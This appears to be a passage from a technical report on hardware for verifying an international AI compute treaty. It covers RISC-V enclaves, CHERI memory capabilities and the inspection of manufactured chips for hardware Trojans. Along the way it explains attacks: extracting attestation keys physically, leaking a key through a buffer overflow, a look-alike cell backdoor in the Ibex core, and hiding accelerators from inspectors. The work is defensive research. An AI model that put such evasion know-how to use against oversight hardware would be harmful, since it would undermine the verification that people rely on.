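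3. The monitor checks that this memory overlaps no other enclave and closes it to the operating system on every core.
4. The monitor checks the page tables and hashes the program together with its addresses and settings.
5. The monitor switches the PMP entries and starts the program.
6. The verifier sends a fresh random number and asks to set up an encrypted connection. The program passes the number and its own connection key to the monitor, which signs them along with the enclave's hash.
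7. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the hashes of the monitor and program with the approved ones. It can then send secret instructions, such as which records to sample.
8. The program reads the records and requests a second signed report that contains its answer. The prover reads this report and forwards it.
9. The operating system asks the monitor to destroy the enclave, and the monitor wipes the memory before returning it.

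On Lee and colleagues' one-gigahertz test chip, hashing a one-megabyte program would take only about half a second, and signing a report about a millisecond. They also built a small enclave program that counts the words in an encrypted message, which took 47,000 clock cycles, or 47 microseconds, per message. However, the states would have to write much of the protocol themselves, because Keystone comes with a case study of remote attestation but no detailed protocol, according to *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022).

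The eighth step is the weak one because Keystone's enclave gets its records through a buffer that the prover's operating system controls. If the prover supplies a false log, the approved program will sign a wrong answer with a valid signature. To prevent this, the records would need their own signatures from a device that observed the work, such as a flexHEG interlock.

### Proofs, bugs and faster processors

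Sanctum has a mathematical proof of its main security properties, which neither OpenTitan nor Caliptra has for its whole design. *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha et al., 2017) describes an idealised enclave platform and proves three properties of it: an attacker can change what an enclave does only through its inputs (integrity), an attacker learns nothing beyond a specified set of observations (confidentiality), and two enclaves with the same measurement behave in the same way (secure measurement).

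They then proved that every operation in a model of Sanctum corresponds to an operation on the ideal platform, so that the same guarantees carry over. For the cache, they had to show that for any enclave e and any two physical addresses p₁ and p₂,

if owner(p₁) = e and owner(p₂) ≠ e, then set(p₁) ≠ set(p₂)

which is the property that the toy computer's regions have. The results for Sanctum and SGX differ:

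| What the attacker can observe | Sanctum model | SGX model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory outside the enclave | secure | secure |
| The cache as well | secure | not secure |
| The cache and page tables | secure | not secure |

The exercise also shows how easily a designer could miss a flaw. If two of an enclave's addresses could point to the same physical memory, an attacker could build two enclaves with identical measurements that behaved differently. The verifier would then accept a signature from the wrong program. Keystone's monitor checks for addresses that share memory in this way in the fourth step above.

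Subramanyan and colleagues published their models and proofs, about 9,000 lines that a computer can check in less than five minutes. A Chinese laboratory could repeat the check without trusting MIT or Berkeley. This matters because Lebedev and Devadas, who helped design Sanctum, also helped write the proofs.

The proofs cover a model of Sanctum, not its C++ code or circuits, so the laboratory would still have to decide whether the model matches the real machine. The proofs also assume that only software can change the contents of memory, that one core runs one thread at a time, and that the hash function is ideal. Subramanyan and colleagues warn that adding one operation to a secure platform can make it insecure, so each combination of Keystone's optional parts might need its own proof.

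*Automated verification of systems software with Serval* presents a tool for proving properties of low-level software and reports that the tool's developers found three bugs in Keystone. Serval gives no guarantees about side channels or concurrent operations.

*Dorami* (2024) points out that in all RISC-V enclave designs of this kind, the monitor shares machine mode with the computer's ordinary firmware, so a bug in the firmware can give an attacker control of the monitor. OpenSBI, a widely used firmware package, contains add-ons from eight vendors, and a sample of its mailing list revealed buffer overflows and missing checks. Keystone's monitor accounts for only about 1,600 of the 10,700 lines of code in machine mode, so an audit of the monitor alone would miss most of the code that could compromise it.

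Neither design is safe on the fastest processors, which save time by predicting the next instructions and starting on them early. Attacks such as Spectre recover secrets from the traces that wrong predictions leave. Sanctum's designers used a simpler core, and Lee and colleagues advise against running Keystone on cores that execute instructions out of order.

In *MI6*, Bourgeat, Lebedev and colleagues (2018) extended Sanctum to a faster, out-of-order processor. They added an instruction that clears the traces programs leave in a core whenever it enters or leaves an enclave. They also separated the queues for memory requests, which closed the bandwidth leaks that Sanctum had left open. Protected programs ran about 16.4 per cent slower on average. They tested the design on FPGAs and, like Sanctum's designers, excluded physical attacks.

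Researchers are still building on this work. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) surveys several later designs, including CURE, which supports more than one type of enclave. *HPCCFA* (2026) uses Keystone in a method for attesting the path a program takes while it runs, which a hash taken at the start cannot show. RISC-V International, the body that maintains the RISC-V standard, has been developing an interface called CoVE for confidential virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. CoVE would make existing software easier to protect, but auditors would have far more code to read because the protected area would include a whole operating system.

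Neither Sanctum nor Keystone appears to have reached a commercial product as a complete system. Costan and colleagues simulated Sanctum's hardware. Keystone has run on a physical chip from SiFive, but the chip's design is closed, and Lee and colleagues had to simulate the root of trust. Keystone needs a secret key for each device, a source of random numbers and a trusted boot process, which OpenTitan or Caliptra could supply. An open chip that combined Keystone with either one would be a sensible prototype for treaty verification.

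### Attacks by the machine's owner

A prover has the machine in its own building, so it can attack the hardware as well as the software. Researchers demonstrated how serious this is in autumn 2025, when they disclosed three physical attacks on commercial enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. ("TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, the industry's term for an enclave and the hardware that supports it.)

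The first two worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail also defeated Intel's and AMD's latest protections on servers with the newer DDR5. In The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025), the researchers say they extracted secret attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status". They could also use the stolen keys to defeat the attestation of Nvidia's AI accelerators and run AI workloads without any of the promised protection.

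The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, according to CyberInsider. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes and that the attacker must also compromise the core of the operating system. That would be a real obstacle for a thief, but a prover already controls its own operating system. At three minutes each, attacking 100,000 servers would take only about 5,000 hours, excluding preparation.

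Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks are outside their products' threat model, according to SecurityWeek, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to fix the problem. Their position is defensible for cloud computing, where the provider has locked server rooms and a reputation to lose. But a treaty can't rely on these products alone, because a prover with a stolen attestation key could sign any report it liked.

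The open designs would do no better as they stand. Sanctum keeps the monitor's attestation key unencrypted in ordinary memory, so anyone who can read the memory chips can read the key. Keystone's basic version does not encrypt memory either.

Keystone's optional protections are more promising for a small program. Lee and colleagues could reserve up to two megabytes of memory on the processor chip, and the monitor needs less than 150 kilobytes. Two benchmarks that fitted entirely on the chip ran at nearly full speed, while the enormous slowdowns affected programs that had to keep moving encrypted data on and off it. A checking program that read a long log in small pieces might well fit on the chip. The prover would then have to open the chip package to reach the program's memory. Keystone's designers did not try to stop that attack, so the chip would still need a tamper-evident enclosure.

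### Would enclaves work for AI monitoring?

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues for using enclaves despite these problems. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil have designed AI services around confidential virtual machines so that users can check that the company cannot read their messages. A treaty auditor could use much the same check to confirm, without seeing anyone's conversations, that a service runs only approved models, applies safety filters and logs its use of computing power. Companies also have a commercial reason to build most of the necessary technology, so governments would not have to force them to start from nothing.

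This argument is strong on cost and timing but much weaker on security. The certificates come from Intel, AMD or Nvidia, which could forge reports just as a dishonest OpenTitan factory could. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors based in one country is probably unacceptable. All three companies are American, so China would have good reason to object.

A setting left out of the measurement can also change how a program behaves without changing its hash, as the security firm Trail of Bits stressed in its audit of WhatsApp's design. Open code and careful engineering can solve this problem, and a small Keystone program has fewer settings to overlook than a confidential virtual machine.

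A more basic difficulty is that an enclave can report on itself but not on the rest of the machine. A prover could run an approved program in one virtual machine and train a forbidden model in another. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 accelerators that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and the prover hides 1 per cent of this capacity:

10^24 / (100 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

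The hidden accelerators would therefore reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in one draft treaty, in about four months. Gloria Z suggests comparing the declared work with power use and network traffic, repeating randomly chosen calculations, and testing whether a declared model is in an accelerator's memory. She still considers the overall problem unsolved.

Gloria Z is more optimistic about physical and side-channel attacks, and expects years of testing and open hardware to make them manageable. That seems plausible for software side channels, because Sanctum and MI6 show that designers can greatly reduce them with moderate overhead. It is less convincing for physical attacks, because the companies that would have to fix them have said they don't intend to. Governments would probably have to pay for that work.

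### The audit questions for Sanctum and Keystone

| Audit question | Sanctum | Keystone |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Yes for the monitor, the added circuits and the processor core. | Yes for the monitor and runtime. The manufactured chip that ran it was closed. |
| Correctness | Proofs cover a model of the design, but not its code or circuits. | Small enough to audit, but Serval's developers found bugs, and firmware with the same privileges is a further risk. |
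| Fabrication match | Not shown. The published tests used no manufactured chip. | Not shown. It depends on the chip that runs it. |
| Physical protection | None. | Optional protection for data outside the chip package, practical only for small programs. |
| Binding | Sees only the data that other software supplies. | The same. |

A dedicated guarantee processor would run only firmware that both states had approved, so it may not need an enclave to protect it from the prover's operating system. Enclaves could still be useful for letting each state run its own checking program on the same chip, after the other state had read and approved it. Neither program could change the other's result or learn which records the other had chosen to sample.

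## CHERI: hardware that limits what each pointer can reach

An enclave keeps programs apart, but many serious flaws occur within a single program, when a mistake lets it read or write the wrong part of memory. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a set of processor extensions that makes the hardware check every read and write. It could protect a verification chip's firmware from programming mistakes, and could separate two states' checking programs on one chip without a full enclave for each.

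Researchers at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, an American research institute, started the CHERI project in 2010. *An Introduction to CHERI* (Watson, Moore and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges funding from DARPA, the American military's research agency, and from the US Air Force. The Chinese government would want to examine the design for itself, and can do so because the specifications are public.

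### A request for 48 bytes

Suppose a verification chip has a simple connection test. The data centre sends a message and states its length, and the chip sends the message back. A 16-byte message arrives and occupies memory addresses 4,096 to 4,111. The chip's 32-byte signing key happens to come next, at addresses 4,112 to 4,143. The firmware, written in the programming language C, copies the message one byte at a time:

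`for (i = 0; i < length; i++) reply[i] = message[i];`

The programmer forgot to compare the stated length with the actual length. If the data centre sends 16 bytes but states a length of 48, the chip returns the message followed by the whole key. The prover can then use the key to sign any report.

This is a memory-safety bug. In C, "message" is a pointer, which on an ordinary processor is just the number 4,096. The number doesn't show where the message ends, so the processor reads address 4,112 just as it reads 4,111. Filardo, Laurie and colleagues (2024) trace the damage from such bugs back to the Morris worm of 1988 and say the bugs still account for most critical vulnerabilities. In *Two Stories for "What is CHERI?"*, Tratt ran a program with a similar mistake on two computers. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, warned that the copying function was dangerous but let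 the program run to the end. A CHERI machine stopped the program partway through the copy.

### How a capability works

CHERI replaces the plain address with a capability, which carries its own limits. The capability for the 16-byte message would contain:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 4,096 | where the pointer currently points |
| Bounds | base 4,096, top 4,112 | the range it may reach |
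| Permissions | read and write | what the program may do there |
| Tag | 1 | whether the capability is valid |

The software that reserves memory for the message sets the bounds. The hardware stores the tag separately from the other fields, and no program can set it to 1 directly. The processor allows a read at address A only if the tag is 1, the permissions include reading, and

base ≤ A < top

With CHERI, the faulty loop copies the first 16 bytes as before. When i reaches 16, A is 4,096 + 16 = 4,112, which is not below the top, so the processor raises an exception and the copying stops before the first byte of the key.

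An attacker might try to forge a capability for the key by sending a message that contains the right bits, with address 4,112 and a length of 32. But the processor sets the tag to 0 wherever a program writes ordinary data, so it would not accept the forgery even if every other bit were correct. There is also no password or random number for the attacker to guess.

An attacker who can already run instructions on the chip could take the valid capability for the message and try to extend its length from 16 bytes to 48. The result would have a tag of 0, because the new range would be larger than the old one. Shrinking the range to 8 bytes would work, because a program may always give up rights.

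RISC-V International (2024) names three properties behind these results. Every valid capability must come from another valid one (provenance), it can never have more rights than its source (monotonicity), and a program cannot use a corrupted one (integrity). According to CTSRD-CHERI's *Architectural rules for capability use*, the hardware gives the firmware the first capabilities at start-up, and these cover the entire address space. An auditor therefore has to trust the first code that runs and how it divides up these rights.

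The protection also depends on how tightly the software sets the bounds. If the programmer stored the message and the key in one record, and the software set the bounds around the whole record, the 48-byte request would succeed. The processor stores bounds in a compressed form, so it cannot represent every large range exactly. The software may have to leave empty space around a large block so that rounding the bounds doesn't expose neighbouring data.

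Bounds alone do not stop a program from keeping an old pointer to memory that now holds something else, such as a new key. CHERI systems can deal with this by revocation, which invalidates old capabilities before the memory is reused.

### Compartments and the code an auditor must trust

A compartment is a part of a program with its own set of capabilities. Code in one compartment cannot reach another's memory unless it receives a capability for that memory. To call another compartment, the code uses a sealed capability, which it can hold and pass on but cannot alter or use to read memory. A controlled jump unseals the capability, so the caller can enter the other compartment only at an agreed point.

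Suppose a verification chip had 30,000 lines of firmware (all of these figures are invented):

| Part of the firmware | Lines |
|---|---|
| Communication | 15,000 |
| Storage and updates | 8,000 |
| Counting operations and checking rules | 5,000 |
| Signing reports | 1,500 |
| Start-up and switching between compartments | 500 |

Without internal barriers, a memory-safety bug anywhere in the 30,000 lines could expose the signing key. If each part had its own compartment, only bugs in the last two parts could expose it, so auditors would have to read 2,000 lines closely to check that the key is protected. To trust the contents of the reports as well, they would have to read the counting code, for a total of 7,000 lines. They would still have to check the connections between compartments, because a communication compartment allowed to request signatures on arbitrary text could get false reports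 signed without stealing the key.

According to a talk about CHERI on the technology site InfoQ, isolating two programs completely is easy, since they can run on two computers, but letting them share some data safely is difficult. With CHERI, the counting compartment could give each state's checking program a read-only capability for the log and nothing else, so neither program could change the log or read the other's memory. Keystone's enclaves can also share memory, but they divide it using a short list of regions, whereas a CHERI program can have as many capabilities as its memory can hold.

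### From research boards to commercial chips

The Cambridge team first added CHERI to MIPS, an older processor family, and later to RISC-V. Arm, the British company whose designs run most mobile phones, began working with the project in 2014. Arm then produced Morello, an experimental version of its Neoverse N1 server processor with CHERI added. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) reports that a limited run of Morello boards began shipping to industry partners that January. Morello showed that CHERI works on a fast modern processor. However, *Upstream target support for CHERI-enabled architectures*, a proposal to compiler developers, notes that Morello was never a commercial product.

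A small security chip needs a much simpler version of CHERI. Microsoft's *What's the smallest variety of CHERI?* (2022) describes an effort to fit CHERI into the cheapest microcontrollers, which have tens to hundreds of kilobytes of memory. That effort became CHERIoT, a version of CHERI with its own small operating system. Its first processor core, CHERIoT-Ibex, extends the core that OpenTitan uses.

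Microsoft does not sell microcontrollers, so in 2024 it moved its CHERIoT work to an open project with several companies, according to CHERIoT Platform (2024). lowRISC built Sonata, a circuit board with an FPGA on which engineers can try CHERIoT before they have a finished chip. *Project Sunburst* (Ferris and Povey, 2025) describes a larger board, Sonata XL, designed to connect to a real Earl Grey chip. That combination would suit an early verification prototype, with Earl Grey holding the keys and CHERIoT running the checking programs.

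The first CHERIoT chip is ICENI, from the British start-up SCI Semiconductor. CHERIoT Platform's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), written by one of SCI's founders, announced in March that the first batch had come back from the factory. The chip uses CHERIoT-Ibex and runs at up to 250 megahertz. Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept to* (2026) reports more than £2 million in orders and £7.7 million in government contracts. SCI designs and packages the chips in Britain, and a factory in Germany makes them.

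Production has been slower than planned. CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025) reported that SCI expected to scale up to mass production early in 2026. In September SCI was still raising money to do so, and in November Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) described the ICENI range as under development. The CHERI Alliance, the technology's trade association, found in *CHERI Adoption* (2026) that most users were still evaluating CHERI, building prototypes or running early pilots. Finney's *CHERI Adoption Study* (2026) lists a shortage of chips, unfinished standards and limited support for Linux among the main obstacles to adoption.

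Anyone who wants to make another chip can use several open designs. lowRISC and SCI have released Sunburst Chip, a complete microcontroller design that reuses many of Earl Grey's blocks. *CHERIoT-Kudu* (Chisnall, 2026) presents a faster open core that can start two instructions at once. For larger programs, lowRISC is developing CHERI Mocha, a 64-bit secure enclave. lowRISC's *A Linux-capable secure enclave chip design with CHERI* reports that an early version starts Linux on an FPGA, though few drivers work yet. Development continues until 2028.

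### A standard that is nearly finished

RISC-V International wants a common version of CHERI, so that the same compilers and operating systems can support chips from different companies. In April 2026, the plan was to approve the standard in the second quarter, but Kurd (2026), in *Standardisation Status*, thought the third quarter was more likely.

The next milestone was the freeze, after which only serious bugs justify a change. The draft first had to pass an architecture review, and the reviewers asked for substantial revisions. RISC-V International's *Notable changes in the RISC-V CHERI specification since v0.9.7.1* lists new binary codes for the instructions, so compilers, simulators and processors built for the previous draft needed updating. In May 2026 developers added initial support for draft 0.9.8.2 to LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools.

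RISC-V International does not appear to have ratified the standard by early December 2026. The current specification is marked "Stable", which means its editors expect few changes but don't rule them out. *Progress of CHERI* (Watson, 2025) reports that the full research operating system already runs on three independently built processors, all on FPGAs, so the design is well tested in that respect.

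Two states that wanted a small verification chip could start now with CHERIoT 1.0. Its specification has been fixed since November 2025, and two cores implement it. According to the CHERI Alliance's *CHERIoT 1.0 Specification Released*, version 2.0 should follow the RISC-V standard and still accept source code written for 1.0. If the states moved to 2.0, they could keep most of their source code but would have to audit the recompiled firmware again.

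### What the proof covers

CHERI has to withstand every program an attacker could write, but testing can only show that it stops particular attacks. Researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh, Arm and SRI therefore proved a general property of Morello's instruction set, the written definition of what each instruction does. Thomas Bauereiss, Brian Campbell, Thomas Sewell and Alasdair Armstrong did most of the work on the proof, according to the team's account on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog.

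The property is called reachable capability monotonicity. Let R(s) be all the capabilities that a program could legitimately derive from those available to it in state s. If the program runs any sequence of instructions and ends in state s′, without an exception or a controlled jump to other code, then

R(s′) ⊆ R(s)

In the example above, a program that starts with a capability for the message alone can never produce one for the key, however many instructions it runs. The researchers translated Arm's official specification into a form that a proof assistant could process, then used the assistant to check every step of the proof. A rival government's laboratory could repeat this check without trusting the people who wrote the proof.

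The formula does not cover what happens after a controlled jump, and compartments depend on such jumps. *Morello-Cerise* (2025) goes further and proves that Morello can securely encapsulate a software component even when unknown code runs around it.

Both proofs are about the specification, so a mistake in Morello's circuits or a deliberate change at the foundry could break the property without contradicting either proof. For CHERIoT-Ibex, Ferris and Povey report that Tom Melham and Louis-Emile Ploix at Oxford formally verified the core itself. This work is closer to what a verifier needs because it covers the RTL that engineers turn into a chip, but it doesn't cover the memories, the other circuits on the chip or the finished silicon.

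### How many bugs, and at what cost

Microsoft's *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (2020) estimates that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have stopped at least two thirds of the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019. Grisenthwaite (2022), presenting the result for Arm, explains that a vulnerability counted as stopped if it would no longer have needed a security update. The analysis was theoretical, as Microsoft did not rerun the attacks on CHERI hardware.

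UKRI (2025), the British research funder that supported much of this work, gives a range of 70 to 100 per cent, depending on the software. Its headline claim uses only the upper figure. UKRI also estimates that memory-safety bugs make up about 70 per cent of all vulnerabilities, so CHERI would stop between

0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and 0.7 × 1.0 = 70%

of the total. Firmware for a verification chip would probably gain less. Caliptra's is already in the memory-safe language Rust, and nearly half of the known bugs in MacDonald and colleagues' test were mistakes such as missing authorisation. CHERI would help more with firmware in C, and with the parts of a Rust program where the programmer has switched off the language's checks.

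Watson puts CHERI's overhead at 2 to 5 per cent. For small chips, Orensanz Martinez (2026), in *CHERI Mocha*, compares the size of three versions of the Ibex core:

| Version | Size in gates | Increase over plain Ibex |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Ibex | 57,000 | – |
| With physical memory protection | 81,000 | 42% |
| With CHERIoT | 90,000 | 57% |

A security chip would normally have some form of memory protection anyway, and CHERIoT adds only 11 per cent to the version of Ibex that has it, compared with 57 per cent to plain Ibex. The extra 33,000 gates over plain Ibex would be about 2 per cent of the fullest version of Caliptra.

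Capabilities also take up memory. On a 32-bit chip, a pointer grows from 4 bytes to 8, and each 8-byte block of memory needs a tag bit. For Earl Grey's 128 kilobytes of working memory, the tags would take 2 kilobytes. If pointers fill a fifth of a program's data, the data grow by a fifth. The log of training operations in the flexHEG design would hardly grow, because it consists of plain numbers.

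### What CHERI leaves to other parts of the chip

CHERI provides neither secure boot nor attestation, and a malicious program running on a CHERI processor can do whatever its capabilities allow. A verification chip would therefore still need a root of trust. SCI Semiconductor (2026) lists secure boot and protected key storage among ICENI's features, but these are additions to CHERI and need a separate audit.

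CHERI also cannot detect flawed logic in the firmware. Firmware that signs a report for anyone who asks may do so without reading outside its bounds, in which case CHERI would not stop it. RISC-V International acknowledges that CHERI does not prevent vulnerable software designs, although it limits what an attacker can do after exploiting one.

Side channels are a separate problem, because a program can leak a key without accessing memory outside its bounds. The University of Cambridge project page lists a recent thesis by Franz Fuchs on defending CHERI against Spectre-type attacks. Small cores such as CHERIoT-Ibex are less exposed to these attacks because they execute instructions in order, but in-order execution does not hide their power use.

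### CHERI in a verification chip

Nobody appears to have built a CHERI-based AI verification chip or published a design for one. Existing work linking CHERI and AI has other purposes. Wallace, in *AI Doesn't Need a Kill Switch. It Needs Boundaries*, proposes using CHERI to limit the damage from a compromised AI component in a device. Moore (2024) mentions that Google Research was releasing an open machine-learning accelerator with CHERI. Protecting an accelerator's software from attack is useful, but it does not let another party check what the accelerator has computed.

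Earl Grey 2, which might be on sale around 2030, is the most likely starting point because its planned CHERI support would put attestation and compartments on one open chip.

The firmware could use the compartments as follows:

1. The start-up code, which both states have read and signed, divides the memory and the chip's other circuits between compartments.
2. The communication compartment gets access to incoming messages and outgoing replies.
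3. The counting compartment gets the measurements from the AI hardware and sole permission to write the log.
4. Each state's checking program gets read-only access to the log and a small working area.
5. The signing compartment alone can use the circuit that holds the key. It accepts only reports in an agreed format from the checking programs.

A hostile message could still crash the communication compartment, and a prover might crash it deliberately to avoid a report. As with enclaves, a missing report should count as a failed inspection. The designers would also have to restrict any circuit that copies data directly into memory, because CHERI checks only what the processor does. A flexHEG interlock would probably contain such a circuit, since the processor is far too slow to move the traffic itself.

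| Audit question | Answer for CHERI |
|---|---|
| Openness | Yes for the specifications and several processor cores. Commercial chips can add features of their own, as ICENI does. |
| Correctness | Unusually strong evidence against memory errors, including proofs about Morello's instruction set and formal verification of CHERIoT-Ibex. Little help with faulty permission checks. |
| Fabrication match | Not shown. |
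| Physical protection | None. |
| Binding | None. CHERI controls the processor's own access to memory and does not observe the AI hardware. |

CHERI could give a physical attacker a new target. Earl Grey's early boot code stores "true" and "false" as values that differ in eight bits, but a capability's tag is a single bit. An attacker who used a laser to change a forged capability's tag from 0 to 1 might gain access to any memory it pointed to. Extra check bits could detect such a change. A laboratory evaluating Earl Grey 2 for a treaty should test specifically for this attack.

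## Checking that a finished chip matches its published design

None of the open designs comes with evidence that a manufactured chip matches its published files. A foundry can receive the correct layout and still make a different chip, so publishing the files is not enough, and someone has to examine the silicon for hardware Trojans.

A Trojan can leak a key, disable a chip or switch off a security check, and it can stay inactive until triggered. No software update can remove it. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, places most of the risk in the early stages of design and manufacturing. Checking only how a chip behaves in the data centre may therefore be too late.

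### Photographing the gates

A chip's transistors are in its lowest layer, underneath many layers of metal wiring. To see the logic gates without stripping off the wiring, engineers can turn the chip over and remove the silicon from the back. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this works on four real chips:

1. They milled away most of the silicon and etched off the rest with a chemical.
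2. A scanning electron microscope took several thousand pictures of the exposed layer, and software stitched these together.
3. The software lined up the result with the layout and cut out a small picture of every cell.
4. It compared each cell with a reference picture of the same type. It also searched for working gates where the layout showed only filler cells, the dummy cells that occupy unused space.

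The test needed chips that differed from their layouts, but nobody can add a gate to finished silicon. Moos had designed the four chips and still had the layouts, so he changed each layout in ten random places instead. The rest of the team then had to find the differences without being told where they were.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
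| Area (square millimetres) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The nanometre figures are the names of the manufacturing processes, and a smaller number means smaller gates. Altogether the team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. At a minute each, one person could check all the false alarms in about nine hours.

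Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that one speck can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The researchers expected a clean room and a microscope built for chips to help.

The result is encouraging, particularly for added gates, but the test was easier than catching a real attacker. The changes were random, whereas an attacker would choose replacements that are hard to see. The pictures also showed the cells but not the wiring above them, so the inspectors could have missed a Trojan that only rerouted wires.

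### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same images to find out why the 28-nanometre chip had caused trouble. A better microscope would solve the problem if the images were at fault, but might not if the cells themselves looked alike.

They compared cells by their vias, the vertical connections between layers, which appear as bright dots in the pictures. For each type of cell they lined up 50 examples and kept the dots that appeared in most of them, which removed much of the noise. They then compared every two types that had the same width but different logic, using

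similarity = matching vias / all vias in the two cells

where a matched pair counts as one. If 12 of 16 vias match, the similarity is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the two patterns are identical.

| Process | Average similarity | Highest similarity | Pairs scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5 |

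All four libraries contained cells that had different logic but looked identical or nearly identical in the pictures. Most of these pairs were logical opposites. For example, an XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they match. Swapping one for the other reverses every output, yet some versions of the two gates have vias in the same places. When the vias match exactly, no method that relies on them can distinguish the cells, even with perfect pictures.

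Better analysis still helped with ordinary swaps. On the original test, the via method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. It could do so because the random swaps did not include the indistinguishable pairs. The method also cut the false alarms for replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip from 343 to 91, but it raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip, where bright marks looked like vias. Analysing the 28-nanometre chip took about a day on a laptop, plus a few hours of human checking.

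An attacker would look for those pairs. To show what such an attacker could do, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, the processor core in OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip. They produced complete layouts at 65 and 28 nanometres and changed no more than three cells in each. The altered core treats every program as if it had the highest privileges. On a verification chip, a malicious program could then bypass secure boot or read the signing key.

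The researchers never manufactured the backdoored chips. They inferred from published pictures of the same cells that the changes would be invisible, so the finding applies to that kind of picture, not to every possible microscope. At 65 nanometres, even the most similar cells were not quite identical, which might give a careful inspector some chance of detecting the changes.

A short test program would also easily catch this backdoor. Because the backdoor is always active, an attempt to read forbidden memory would succeed where it should fail. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a version with a secret trigger would need many more swaps. Each extra swap needs a suitable look-alike, which may not exist. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on electron microscopy alone, but weaker evidence that a foundry could hide a sophisticated Trojan this way.

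The larger limitation is that Dorschel and colleagues considered only swaps between cells of the same library. A foundry acting on a government's orders could also change the doping, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor behaves, without altering any visible shape. Special electron-microscope techniques can reveal such changes, but taking good pictures of a whole chip this way would be expensive. Dorschel and colleagues think no practical defence exists against an attacker with no restrictions.

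### Avoiding the look-alikes

Designers can prevent look-alike swaps with little effort if they plan for it. They identify the pairs of cells in a library that look the same in pictures and tell the design software not to use either cell. The foundry still has those cells and could insert one, but it would not resemble anything in the published design, so the swap would show up in the pictures.

Dorschel and colleagues tried this on the 28-nanometre Ibex by banning the nine types of cell that make up the five identical pairs. The chip's area grew by 0.013 per cent, its timing worsened by 0.047 per cent and its power use rose by 0.022 per cent. The analysis has to be done only once for each library. A foundry could also supply the via positions directly, so the states would not need to photograph a sample chip first.

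Two states that commission a verification chip should adopt this rule from the start. It would cost almost nothing and would not require them to trust each other. Adding it later would require a new layout and new masks, so the rule cannot help with Earl Grey chips that Nuvoton has already made.

The rule matters less if inspectors have no layout to compare the pictures with. Both experiments assumed a trustworthy layout, but the public usually cannot see the layout even of an open-source chip. *ZTEE*, an essay on trustworthy chip supply chains by the cryptocurrency research organisation Flashbots, attributes this to foundries' secrecy agreements. A foundry gives its customers a process design kit, which contains the cell library and the rules for using it, and the agreements that cover the kit also cover any layout made with it.

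The most advanced open kit Flashbots found was for a 130-nanometre process. Flashbots estimates that making the same chip at 130 nanometres instead of 28 could cost 20 times as much, and that its speed and power efficiency could be five to ten times worse. A treaty chip with a fully public layout would therefore be slow and expensive, though perhaps still good enough to hold keys and sign reports.

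Alternatively, the foundry could show a modern layout to inspectors from both states without publishing it. The inspectors would need to check the layout against the RTL with their own software and the silicon against the layout with a microscope. Without the first check, they could prove only that the chip matched the layout, which might itself contain a Trojan.

Comparing finished chips with each other is no substitute for checking them against the design. It would reveal a chip that differed from the rest, but not a Trojan that was in all of them. Flashbots points out that even a perfect match with the design would not reveal whether the factory had kept a copy of a chip's secret key.

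### How many chips to open

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so inspectors have to open a sample and infer whether the rest match the published design. The sample size they need depends on how the cheating was done.

If someone has altered the factory masks, every chip made with them contains the change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this kind of attack on a whole production run as the more serious threat from states. It is the easier case for inspectors, however, because they need to open only one chip if their method can detect the change. Opening more chips does not help if the method cannot detect it.

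A prover could instead have a small batch of doctored chips made separately and mix them in with honest ones. If a fraction p of the chips are doctored and inspectors open n at random, the chance of picking at least one doctored chip is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each chip has a probability p of being doctored, the probability that none of n chips is doctored is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 300, the inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one doctored chip, the same as for the opened flexHEG enclosures.

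Whether 1 per cent is a sensible target depends on what the prover could do with the doctored chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators, each of which can perform 10^15 operations a second and has its own verification chip. The prover wants to use the accelerators with doctored chips for a secret training run of 10^26 operations.

| Doctored chips | Chance that 300 inspections include one | Inspections for a 95% chance | Time for the secret run |
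|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | almost 100% | 29 | 116 days |
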